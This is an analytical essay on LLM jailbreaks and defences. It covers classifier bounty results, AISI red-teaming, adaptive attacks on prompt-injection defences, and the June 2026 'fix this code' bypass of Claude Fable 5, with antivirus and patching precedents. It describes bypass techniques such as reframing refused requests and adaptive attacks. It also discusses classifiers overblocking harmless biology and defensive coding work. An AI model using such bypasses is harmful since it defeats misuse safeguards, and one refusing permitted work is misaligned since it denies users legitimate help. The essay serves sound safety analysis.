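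| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

At the old system's rate, testers would have found about four serious jailbreaks in 226,000 queries. They found two, a difference that could be due to chance. At the same rate, they would have found about eleven in the two-stage version, but they found five. This is firmer evidence of a lower rate, although Anthropic had changed the questions and the payments by then.

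Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the old design were universal, meaning they got the model to answer all eight questions at half detail. Finding each one took 27 hours on average. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak against the same basic design in the first bounty programme. The difference may be due to the thresholds. The earlier prototype refused 44% of real traffic, while the researchers now set the old design to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Much of the protection in the first test probably came from refusing so often. Testers found one universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours.

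The final version adds linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer, so they need almost no extra compute. This version flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic and used about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's.

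That is a strong result for a filter that disturbs so few users, but a bounty programme does not attract every capable attacker. No participant had found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme later found several, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version could have similar weaknesses.

An attacker who gets past the classifiers may end up with a less capable model. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Because the drop differed between the two, attackers who keep searching might find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

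### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own team of attackers, which had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Companies used some of these findings to change their safeguards. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic describes weaknesses that British and American government testers found in its classifiers. The company patched some of them individually, but one universal jailbreak led it to rethink the design.

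AISI's best-known figure compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer requests about biological misuse and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, to get the second to do so.

The two times measure different kinds of work. On the first system, the expert found and applied an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time its inventor spent on it. On the second, the testers had to invent their own attack. The change still matters because it means public attacks no longer worked well enough. But if someone published the new attack, the next person might again need only minutes, until the developer patched it.

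The figure also comes from one pair of systems. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes it as an improvement "between model generations", which makes it sound like a general trend. AISI does not name the systems or say they came from the same developer. It warns that a model's compliance does not show whether its answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

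Xander Davies, who leads the team, calls time a "pretty rough metric". An attack may take longer because the safeguards are better, or because the tester is less experienced or happened to try the wrong idea first. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies gave approximate times for other comparisons.

| Comparison | Better defended | Less well defended |
|---|---|---|
| Same model: biological misuse and other harmful topics | 5 hours | 10 minutes |
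| Recent models from different developers | 5 hours | 30 minutes |

Developers have concentrated on a few topics. A classifier trained to recognise advice on biological weapons won't block advice on fraud. Biological weapons are also relatively easy to filter, because few people have a harmless reason to ask for the most dangerous details. A similarly strict filter for hacking would block harmless requests from many programmers.

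The differences between developers come mainly from how much they spend on building and testing defences and which products they deploy those defences on. Greater capability alone does not make a model much harder to jailbreak. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

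Open-weight models are the easiest targets. Users can switch off any classifier and remove the refusal training with little effort, and the developer cannot patch copies it no longer controls.

### GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5

In spring 2026, AISI tested the safeguards OpenAI built to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had provided, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. OpenAI made a patch, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the patch.

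For GPT-5.6, released in July, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI still considers it likely that some exist for any model, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. The company says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, mitigates it and tests again.

AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 SOL launched, some within hours. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security company Penligent, cites OpenAI's system card for this. The attacks worked throughout long tasks and did not seem to make the model worse at hacking, so jailbreaks do not always cause the loss of ability that Cunningham and colleagues measured. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks. If OpenAI was fixing them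 between rounds, the fixes did not stop AISI from finding more.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the fixes held. AISI has published a post on GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities but no separate report on the safeguards of GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5, so the public assurance that the GPT-5.6 fixes worked comes from OpenAI. For Fable 5, Anthropic cites the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the safeguards from before and after the June 2026 patch and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Willison (2026) noted that month that Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its Mythos models, which include Fable 5.

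*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the cost of jailbreaking four leading models to get help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, below an estimated cost of $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300, and jailbreaking Grok on its weakest topic cost $24.

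The $14,000 is a lower limit on the cost of the automated attacks that FAR.AI tried. AISI's experts needed only hours to break GPT-5.6 before its release, and a few hours of an expert's time would normally cost much less than that. Both results may be right, since OpenAI patched the reported attacks before launch and people can try ideas that an automated search misses.

Attackers can also succeed without a universal jailbreak. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026), disguising a request in a fixed way hardly ever worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. The strongest of these got harmful answers from Opus 4.8 to about 11% of requests. Franco concludes that even the best models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated pressure. That is true if the attacker is content with any harmful answer, but an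 11% rate would be much less useful to someone who needs answers to ten particular questions.

### Twelve published defences

Developers and researchers often test a defence with a fixed set of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences with attackers who adapted to each one. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the original papers had claimed attack success rates near zero. In fixed tests, attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

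| Type of defence | Name | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markings in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% each |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
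| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

More than 500 people took part in an online competition. On a selected set of tasks, they collectively beat every defence, while the automated search succeeded on 69%.

The difference between the original and new rates shows how little one can learn from a fixed test. Prompt-Guard, probably an earlier version of one of these detectors, had stopped nearly all the public role-play prompts in Chu and colleagues' test.

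The study provides less direct evidence about jailbreaks than its title suggests. Most of the 12 defences are meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that a model reads while working for another person. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues did not test Constitutional Classifiers, and three of the four detectors they tested use small, older types of language model.

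Nasr and colleagues also gave the attackers a lot of computing power and, in the tests against detectors, the score the detector assigned to each attempt. This is normal in security research, where the aim is to learn whether a defence can fail at all, but it does not show how much an ordinary attacker would have to spend or whether he would give up first. They still recommend keeping detectors, because these can stop unsophisticated attackers.

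### Whether the higher cost deters attackers

One reading of these results is that the same cycle continues, in which AISI finds new universal jailbreaks, the companies patch them, and AISI finds more. Davies expects this to go on because attackers improve whenever defenders do, and he thinks the problem is far from solved.

The other reading is that finding a new jailbreak after each patch now takes enough time and skill to keep most attackers out, even if experts always get through in the end. In 2023, anyone could copy a DAN prompt from Reddit and use it on GPT-3.5. Getting a leading model to help with biological weapons now takes specialists hours of work, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

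No study here counted how many attackers give up. The tests measure the effort needed to find a jailbreak, which only the first person has to make. Anyone they share it with can use it with little effort until the developer notices. Automation may also make the search easier. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

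An attacker can also choose a different model, and has little reason to spend $14,000 on Fable 5 if Grok 4.5 gives equally useful help for less than $300. The second reading is therefore convincing only for help that only the best-defended models can provide, and mainly for biological and chemical weapons. On most other topics, a practised attacker still needs only minutes, and the patching cycle looks much as it did in 2023.

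AISI argues for strong safeguards because they can delay misuse, even though they will not stop all of it. This delay, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", gives defenders time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. The buffer may be short for cyberattacks. When AISI compared open and closed models in 2026, two recent open models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

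## The Claude Fable 5 patch of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which went only to a small group of vetted partners. When Fable 5's classifiers blocked a request about a restricted subject, such as hacking or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on disruption to users, not a false positive rate.

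### "Fix this code"

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around the classifiers. Much of what outsiders know about their report comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic had asked to review it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. The model refused to review the code for security issues but corrected the flaws when asked to "fix this code." The researchers then turned its output, partly by hand, into scripts that tested the corrections. Anthropic adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

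In the restaurant example, the chatbot won't say what is in the house sauce. But when a customer describes his own failed attempt at making it and asks what went wrong, the chatbot tells him that he left out the anchovies. His request involves no role-play, cipher or foreign language, and helping people cook is part of the chatbot's job.

Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that the US government learned of Amazon's findings partly through a phone call to the White House from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned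 on 1 July with a patch.

### A block rate for one technique

The patch is a retrained classifier that targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that any information that gets through in the rest is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The company acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't say how many.

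The 99% block rate is evidence that the patch stops the published technique, but not that it stops the whole attack family. Anthropic gives no block rate for other everyday coding requests that would also require the model to notice a flaw, and it doesn't say how many prompts it tested.

Peng and colleagues' classifier blocked variants of attacks with recognisable features, such as a cipher or a gradual build-up over a conversation. But a request to fix code looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or a programmer, so a classifier that caught every variant would probably have to block a large share of ordinary programming requests.

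The patch may do little to stop an attacker from finding the flaws described in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests, and it could find the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. The patch matters more for flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't.

The US government's testers praised both the pre-patch and post-patch safeguards, so we can't tell from their verdict how much the patch improved them.

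### The safety margin

Many cybersecurity tasks are dual use, meaning they can help both attackers and defenders. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorised test attacks, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
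| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws, analysing logs | Allow, although some mistaken blocks will occur |

Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch. It expected this to frustrate users but wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available.

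Anthropic ranks two kinds of jailbreak below universal ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of harmful help. A minor jailbreak gets answers to requests inside the safety margin, or sometimes to ambiguous requests, but not to clearly harmful ones.

Tricking the restaurant's chatbot into discussing tomatoes would be a minor jailbreak. A wider margin gives people more blocked requests to get around, so it may lead to more reported jailbreaks even as it makes serious ones harder. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of a model's safety.

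Anthropic considered every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June to be minor. Its list supports this for much of what Amazon's researchers obtained, because it rates fixing already identified flaws as benign and finding flaws that other tools can find as low-risk. The list gives less support for the code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic describes the reported behaviour as routine defensive work, but the list rates writing exploits as high-risk.

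### The argument over Amazon's report

Anthropic mainly argued that the technique gave attackers nothing new. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

This is good evidence that the particular results in Amazon's report were not dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted. An attacker could submit code with undiscovered flaws, and Fable 5 might find some that weaker models would miss. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes such a test.

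Moussouris went further and argued that there had been no bypass. Programmers need a model to fix flaws, explain the fixes and write tests for them, and she considers this the most valuable thing a model can do for defence. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at this work.

Under the usual definition, though, it was a jailbreak, because Fable 5 refused to look for flaws in the code and then revealed them when the researchers asked differently. Anthropic also calls it a bypass. Moussouris argues more convincingly that Anthropic should not have blocked the review. But Kahn notes that the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to locate weaknesses. Defenders and attackers would get the same information, and its value to each depends on who can act on it first.

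The government treated the report as a national security matter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order did not explain the concern in detail, and Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic objected that recalling models for such jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry, because every model has them.

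About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that models like Fable 5 are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Their support shows that many specialists thought the controls would harm defenders, but it does not independently confirm Moussouris's account, because she said the colleagues who signed with her had not read Amazon's paper. She believed she was the only outside expert who had.

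Some critics also questioned the government's motives. CyberScoop quotes Senator Mark Warner asking whether objective security concerns were behind the decision, given the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Kahn cites an Axios report in which a source suggested that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris had worsened tensions, because the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat". That claim is weak evidence for why the government acted, since it comes from one anonymous source.

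After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the patch had slowed defensive work, as she had predicted. Anthropic's admission about false positives supports her claim, although neither she nor the company measured the delay. She also argued that attackers could use other models. The patch could therefore work as Anthropic claims and still help defenders very little.

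### Pliny the Liberator's claim

A separate dispute began soon after the launch, when a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes his method as prompting with several AI agents. He posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what he said was the model's system prompt.

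Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had not jailbroken Fable 5's safety systems. It said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which the company called a well-known limitation of nearly all language models. The classifiers work separately, so getting past the model's refusals does not switch them off. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got past its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

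SecurityWeek reports no outside check of either side's claims. An independent tester would need to confirm which model wrote the answers and whether they contained anything the classifiers should have blocked. Only Anthropic can search its usage records, and a search can miss a successful attack if the software or staff reviewing the answers don't recognise them as harmful.

The two sides may also define "jailbreak" differently. If Fable 5 wrote any of the answers after first refusing, Pliny had defeated its refusal training, which many researchers would count as a jailbreak of the model. That would not show that he could get help with a serious cyberattack. The system prompt is even weaker evidence, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not treat revealing them as a security risk.

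Schneier (2026) nevertheless wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". That is too strong if it means that Fable 5 would now help with attacks in general, because neither Pliny's screenshots nor Amazon's results establish this.

### Scoring a jailbreak

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates each jailbreak on four criteria.

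| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

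The sum of the four scores determines the level, as SecurityBrief UK also explains. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals a dangerous, previously unknown flaw in widely used software or becomes more harmful when combined with another jailbreak.

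If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have received a high rating. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell. A jailbreak can therefore become less severe without any patch, as other tools gain the same capability.

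The scale is meant to set how urgently a developer responds. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. A developer could take longer to respond to a narrow jailbreak that exposes only what a free scanner would find.

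If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the finding would be rated CJS-0. Anthropic nevertheless retrained a classifier in less than three weeks and accepted more false positives, presumably because the model was under export controls. The rating depends heavily on the score for capability gain. If the assessors gave even one point instead of zero, the other three criteria would also count, and a three-word request printed in newspapers would score highly for discoverability.

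Developers usually make such judgements themselves. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support the CJS scale but warn that companies have an incentive to understate severity, because a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. They want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them and publish statistics on how long fixes take. Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models for developers, says companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

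### Looser classifiers from August

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. In July, Moussouris mocked it for blocking a question about bee flatulence. On 7 August, Anthropic replaced it with a narrower classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks to a less capable model by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could now help users with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback model, by then Opus 5.

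The company says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no miss rate. The 85% figure measures how much less often the classifier interrupts users, not whether the change made biological misuse easier.

Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Anthropic says the safeguards now produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because users may look for flaws in software, though not develop exploits for them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions per session, which is a different measure because interventions include justified blocks.

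Part of the improvement comes from a change in what Anthropic allows. Under the September rules, Amazon's researchers could have asked Fable 5.1 directly to look for flaws in source code. Anthropic now allows much of what the June patch was meant to block, though it still prohibits exploits. The change supports Moussouris's view that the original boundary was in the wrong place.

Moussouris had complained that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos, the less restricted model. In August, Anthropic widened access by making Mythos 5 available through Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). This gives defenders some of the stronger model's abilities while keeping the classifiers on Fable.

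### Reports since the patch

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks. It is unpaid, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unusually open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Participants in the company's programme for reporting biological and chemical weapons jailbreaks must accept an agreement that forbids them to disclose jailbreaks, even those Anthropic has fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the pressure on Anthropic after the suspension.

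Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many reports the cyber programme has received or how many led to patches. In September, after tests by two outside organisations and automated attacks by Gray Swan, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 (quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*).

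This assurance is narrower than Anthropic's June statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. On the CJS scale, a universal jailbreak could fall below the critical level if it were hard to use and its discoverer kept it secret, so the September statement doesn't rule out that someone has found one.

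## Antivirus signatures and software patches as precedents

The cycle of patches and variants is older than language models. From the late 1980s, antivirus companies updated their products to recognise each new computer virus, and virus writers wrote the next one differently to avoid detection. Software companies go through a similar cycle when they repair flaws that attackers could exploit.

### How viruses outgrew signatures

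A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. The first viruses spread identical copies. *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how researchers picked out a sequence of bytes that was unique to a new virus and present in every copy. This sequence was the virus's signature, and the scanner searched every program on the computer for it. According to Securelist, the research site of the antivirus company Kaspersky, the earliest scanners often looked for the exact bytes at a fixed position in the file.

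Virus writers then began to encrypt their viruses, scrambling the body and adding a short routine to unscramble it when the infected program ran. Most of these viruses used a new key for each copy, so the body differed from copy to copy. The unscrambling routine stayed the same, so scanners could search for that instead. But it was often only 10 to 15 bytes long, and a signature that short is more likely to occur by chance in a harmless program.

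Polymorphic viruses, which appeared in 1990, carry a "mutation engine" that writes a new unscrambling routine for every copy. Some engines could produce billions of billions of billions of different routines. For several years, antivirus companies wrote a separate detection program for each of the more complex viruses. These programs took a lot of skilled work to write, slowed the scanner and caused more false alarms.

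The next solution was emulation. The scanner runs a suspicious program inside a simulated computer, where it can do no damage, and waits for any virus to unscramble itself. It then searches the simulated memory for a signature taken from the virus's body. A new unscrambling routine doesn't help the virus, because the virus still has to unscramble its body to run. Nachenberg reports that companies could add a new polymorphic virus to their scanners within minutes or hours, when it had once taken days or months.

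But emulation is slow. A scanner that emulated each program for five minutes would catch almost every polymorphic virus, but nobody would put up with the wait. If it stopped after 15 instructions, it would miss viruses that start with instructions that do nothing. Stepan, a Microsoft researcher, proposed translating the suspicious code so that it could run safely at close to normal speed.

Metamorphic viruses, which followed in the late 1990s, rewrite the body itself, so there may be no fixed signature even after emulation. Scanners can look for them using heuristics, which are rules for spotting suspicious features such as code that writes to other programs. Other products monitor behaviour and block suspicious actions as they happen. Both methods can catch new viruses, but they can also flag a harmless installer. Symantec's *Hunting for Metamorphic* notes that behaviour blocking never became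 as popular as scanning.

Some defences against jailbreaks resemble these methods. The text patterns that Peng and colleagues tested are signatures, and they failed on variants for the same reason. A classifier that reads the model's answer is more like an emulator, because it checks for harmful content once it appears. But a virus has to unscramble itself on the victim's computer, where the scanner can detect it, whereas an attacker can ask for the answer in cipher and decode it elsewhere.

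### Why no detector can be perfect

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can tell every virus from every harmless program without error. Suppose somebody claims to have such a detector, D. A virus writer can then build a program, C, that uses D as follows:

1. C runs D on C itself.
2. If D reports that C is a virus, C does nothing.
3. If D reports that C is harmless, C infects other programs.

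D is wrong about C in either case, so a perfect detector can't exist.

*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) derives the same result from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program P, one can build a new program that runs P and then infects a file. The new program reaches the infection only if P stops, so a perfect virus detector could also determine whether P stops, which is impossible. P might itself infect files, so Evans first redirects P's changes to temporary copies.

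The proof shows only that every detector must be wrong about some programs, not how many there are or whether anyone will ever come across them. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch a large number of viruses. Antivirus companies do this, since nobody would buy a product that avoided missing viruses by flagging every program.

Cohen also described the cycle of patches and variants, in which defenders can write a detector for any particular virus and attackers can then write a virus that evades it. In his example, a detector refuses to run any program whose first line is 1234567, and a virus writer who knows this changes the line to 123456. Misspelling a few words in a DAN prompt worked in much the same way.

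His proof doesn't apply directly to jailbreaks. A virus detector has to predict what a program will do, while a chatbot's developer can generate the answer and check it before the user sees it. The hard part is deciding whether the answer is harmful.

Cohen found a similar difficulty in detecting viruses by their behaviour. A compiler is a program that turns source code into a program the computer can run. When a compiler produces a new version of itself, it meets Cohen's definition of a virus, although it is working as intended. He concluded that precise detection by behaviour is impossible too. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a behaviour monitor couldn't be perfect, but someone would first have to define malicious behaviour precisely enough to leave useful programs alone, which is the same trouble Anthropic had with "fix this code".

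### Ten-byte fragments of attack code

A list of signatures would still be enough if an attack had only a few possible variations. *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (Song, Locasto and colleagues, 2007) tested this on shellcode, code that an attacker inserts into a running program through a flaw. Attackers often encrypt shellcode and put a short decoder in front of it, as in a polymorphic virus.

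Song and colleagues ran the same shellcode 10,000 times through each of six engines that generate such decoders, and measured how much the decoders varied. The engines scored between 0.07 and 0.91, on a scale where completely random bytes score 1. One of the better ones, CLET, scored 0.63 but left the same nine-byte string in every decoder, which was enough for a signature. They then removed this weakness by using the highest-scoring engine to disguise CLET's decoders.

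Song and colleagues also ran an automated search for ten-byte sequences that modify nearby code, as a decoder has to. After several weeks it had found about two million and was still finding more. They concluded that defenders who list attacks will always be behind, and that it is ultimately safer to model normal traffic and treat everything else as suspicious.

The search doesn't show how common such sequences are, because two million is a tiny fraction of the 2^80 (about 10^24) possible ten-byte sequences. Many of the two million would also need more code to decode anything. The researchers estimate that covering 30-byte decoders would take about 2^240 signatures, but that is the number of all possible 30-byte strings, so it is an upper limit. CLET's nine-byte string shows that real attack tools can vary much less than they could in theory.

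Modelling normal use works best when normal use is narrow. The restaurant chain could limit its chatbot to questions about bookings, opening hours and the menu, which would stop the retired cook disguise and every other one. A general-purpose chatbot can't do this, because its ordinary users also ask for role-play, translations and poems.

### The life of a software flaw

A software flaw often exists for years before anyone notices it. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, describes two ways it can become public. In the first, a researcher finds the flaw and tells the company that makes the software, which announces the flaw and releases a patch at the same time. In the second, an attacker finds it first and exploits it in secret, perhaps with a few associates, until someone notices and the company releases a patch.

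Attacks usually increase after a flaw is announced, especially once someone publishes a tool that exploits it. The patch can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program can reveal the flaw. Rescorla mentioned this only as a persistent rumour, but it is now a routine technique. In open-source software, the changed lines are already public.

A patch protects only people who install it, and Rescorla notes that many computers remain vulnerable months later. Administrators have to test patches and may need to take systems offline to install them. To decide which to install first, many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws from 0 to 10 by how easy they are to exploit and how much damage they allow (Log4Shell scored 10). Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks also considers whether an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. This matters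 less for software flaws, because an attacker who wants to break into a particular system gains nothing from a flaw in a different one.

### Whether patching uses up the flaws

Rescorla doubted that all this work made software safer. Publishing a flaw leads to attacks on everyone who hasn't installed the patch, so it helps only if attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway. Let p be the chance that they would, C_priv the cost of their attacks while the flaw is secret, and C_pub the cost of attacks after it becomes public. Publishing reduces the expected cost only if

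p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, p, the chance that attackers find the same flaw, has to be above 80%. But if a program has a practically endless supply of flaws, p is close to zero for any one of them, because attackers will probably find different ones.

Rescorla examined four operating systems to see whether the supply of undiscovered flaws was running out: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and RedHat Linux 7.0. If it was, reports of new flaws should have become rarer as each system aged, but he found no clear decline in any of them. He also grouped flaws from a larger set of programs by the year they first appeared, and only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. He acknowledged that the data were poor and that he couldn't measure how hard people were looking. He concluded that the benefit of looking for flaws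 was unproven, and that some of the effort might be better spent on recovering from attacks and installing patches faster.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) repeated the test on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. They traced 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 back to the version that introduced each one. Of these, 87 (62%) were what they call foundational, meaning they were already in the first version studied.

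Reports of foundational flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter used a statistical model to estimate that people had found 67.6% of all foundational flaws by the end, which would leave about 42. The estimate is uncertain, because only one of the seven models they tried fitted the data acceptably. Progress was slow, since it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the foundational flaws.

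They also couldn't measure how much effort people put into finding flaws, so the number of reports may have fallen partly because fewer people were looking at old code. OpenBSD is also a favourable case, since its developers actively searched for flaws. But Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Both became less vulnerable over time, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

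OpenBSD improved because it kept old code. In the last version, 61% of the lines had not changed since the first, so removing a flaw from them usually removed it for good. Language models may be replaced too quickly for fixes to accumulate in the same way. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than three months after Fable 5, and retraining can change any of a model's weights. Each new model may therefore have some new weaknesses, as Gemma 3 did.

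### Where the software comparison fails

A typical software flaw is in a specific place in the code. For example, a program may copy a user's name into a space for 100 characters without checking its length, so a longer name overwrites other data. The patch adds a length check at that point, and no long name, in any language, can overflow that space. Programmers sometimes get the patch wrong, but they can tell what a correct one would have to do.

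When a model explains the house sauce to a retired cook, there is no faulty line of code to correct. The refusal and the recipe both depend on weights that also affect everything else the model does. A developer can add examples of retired cooks to the training data, but can't identify a change that would stop every role-play. Researchers can sometimes locate part of a behaviour. Li and colleagues found neurons that contribute to toxic words, but turning those neurons down did not eliminate the toxic output.

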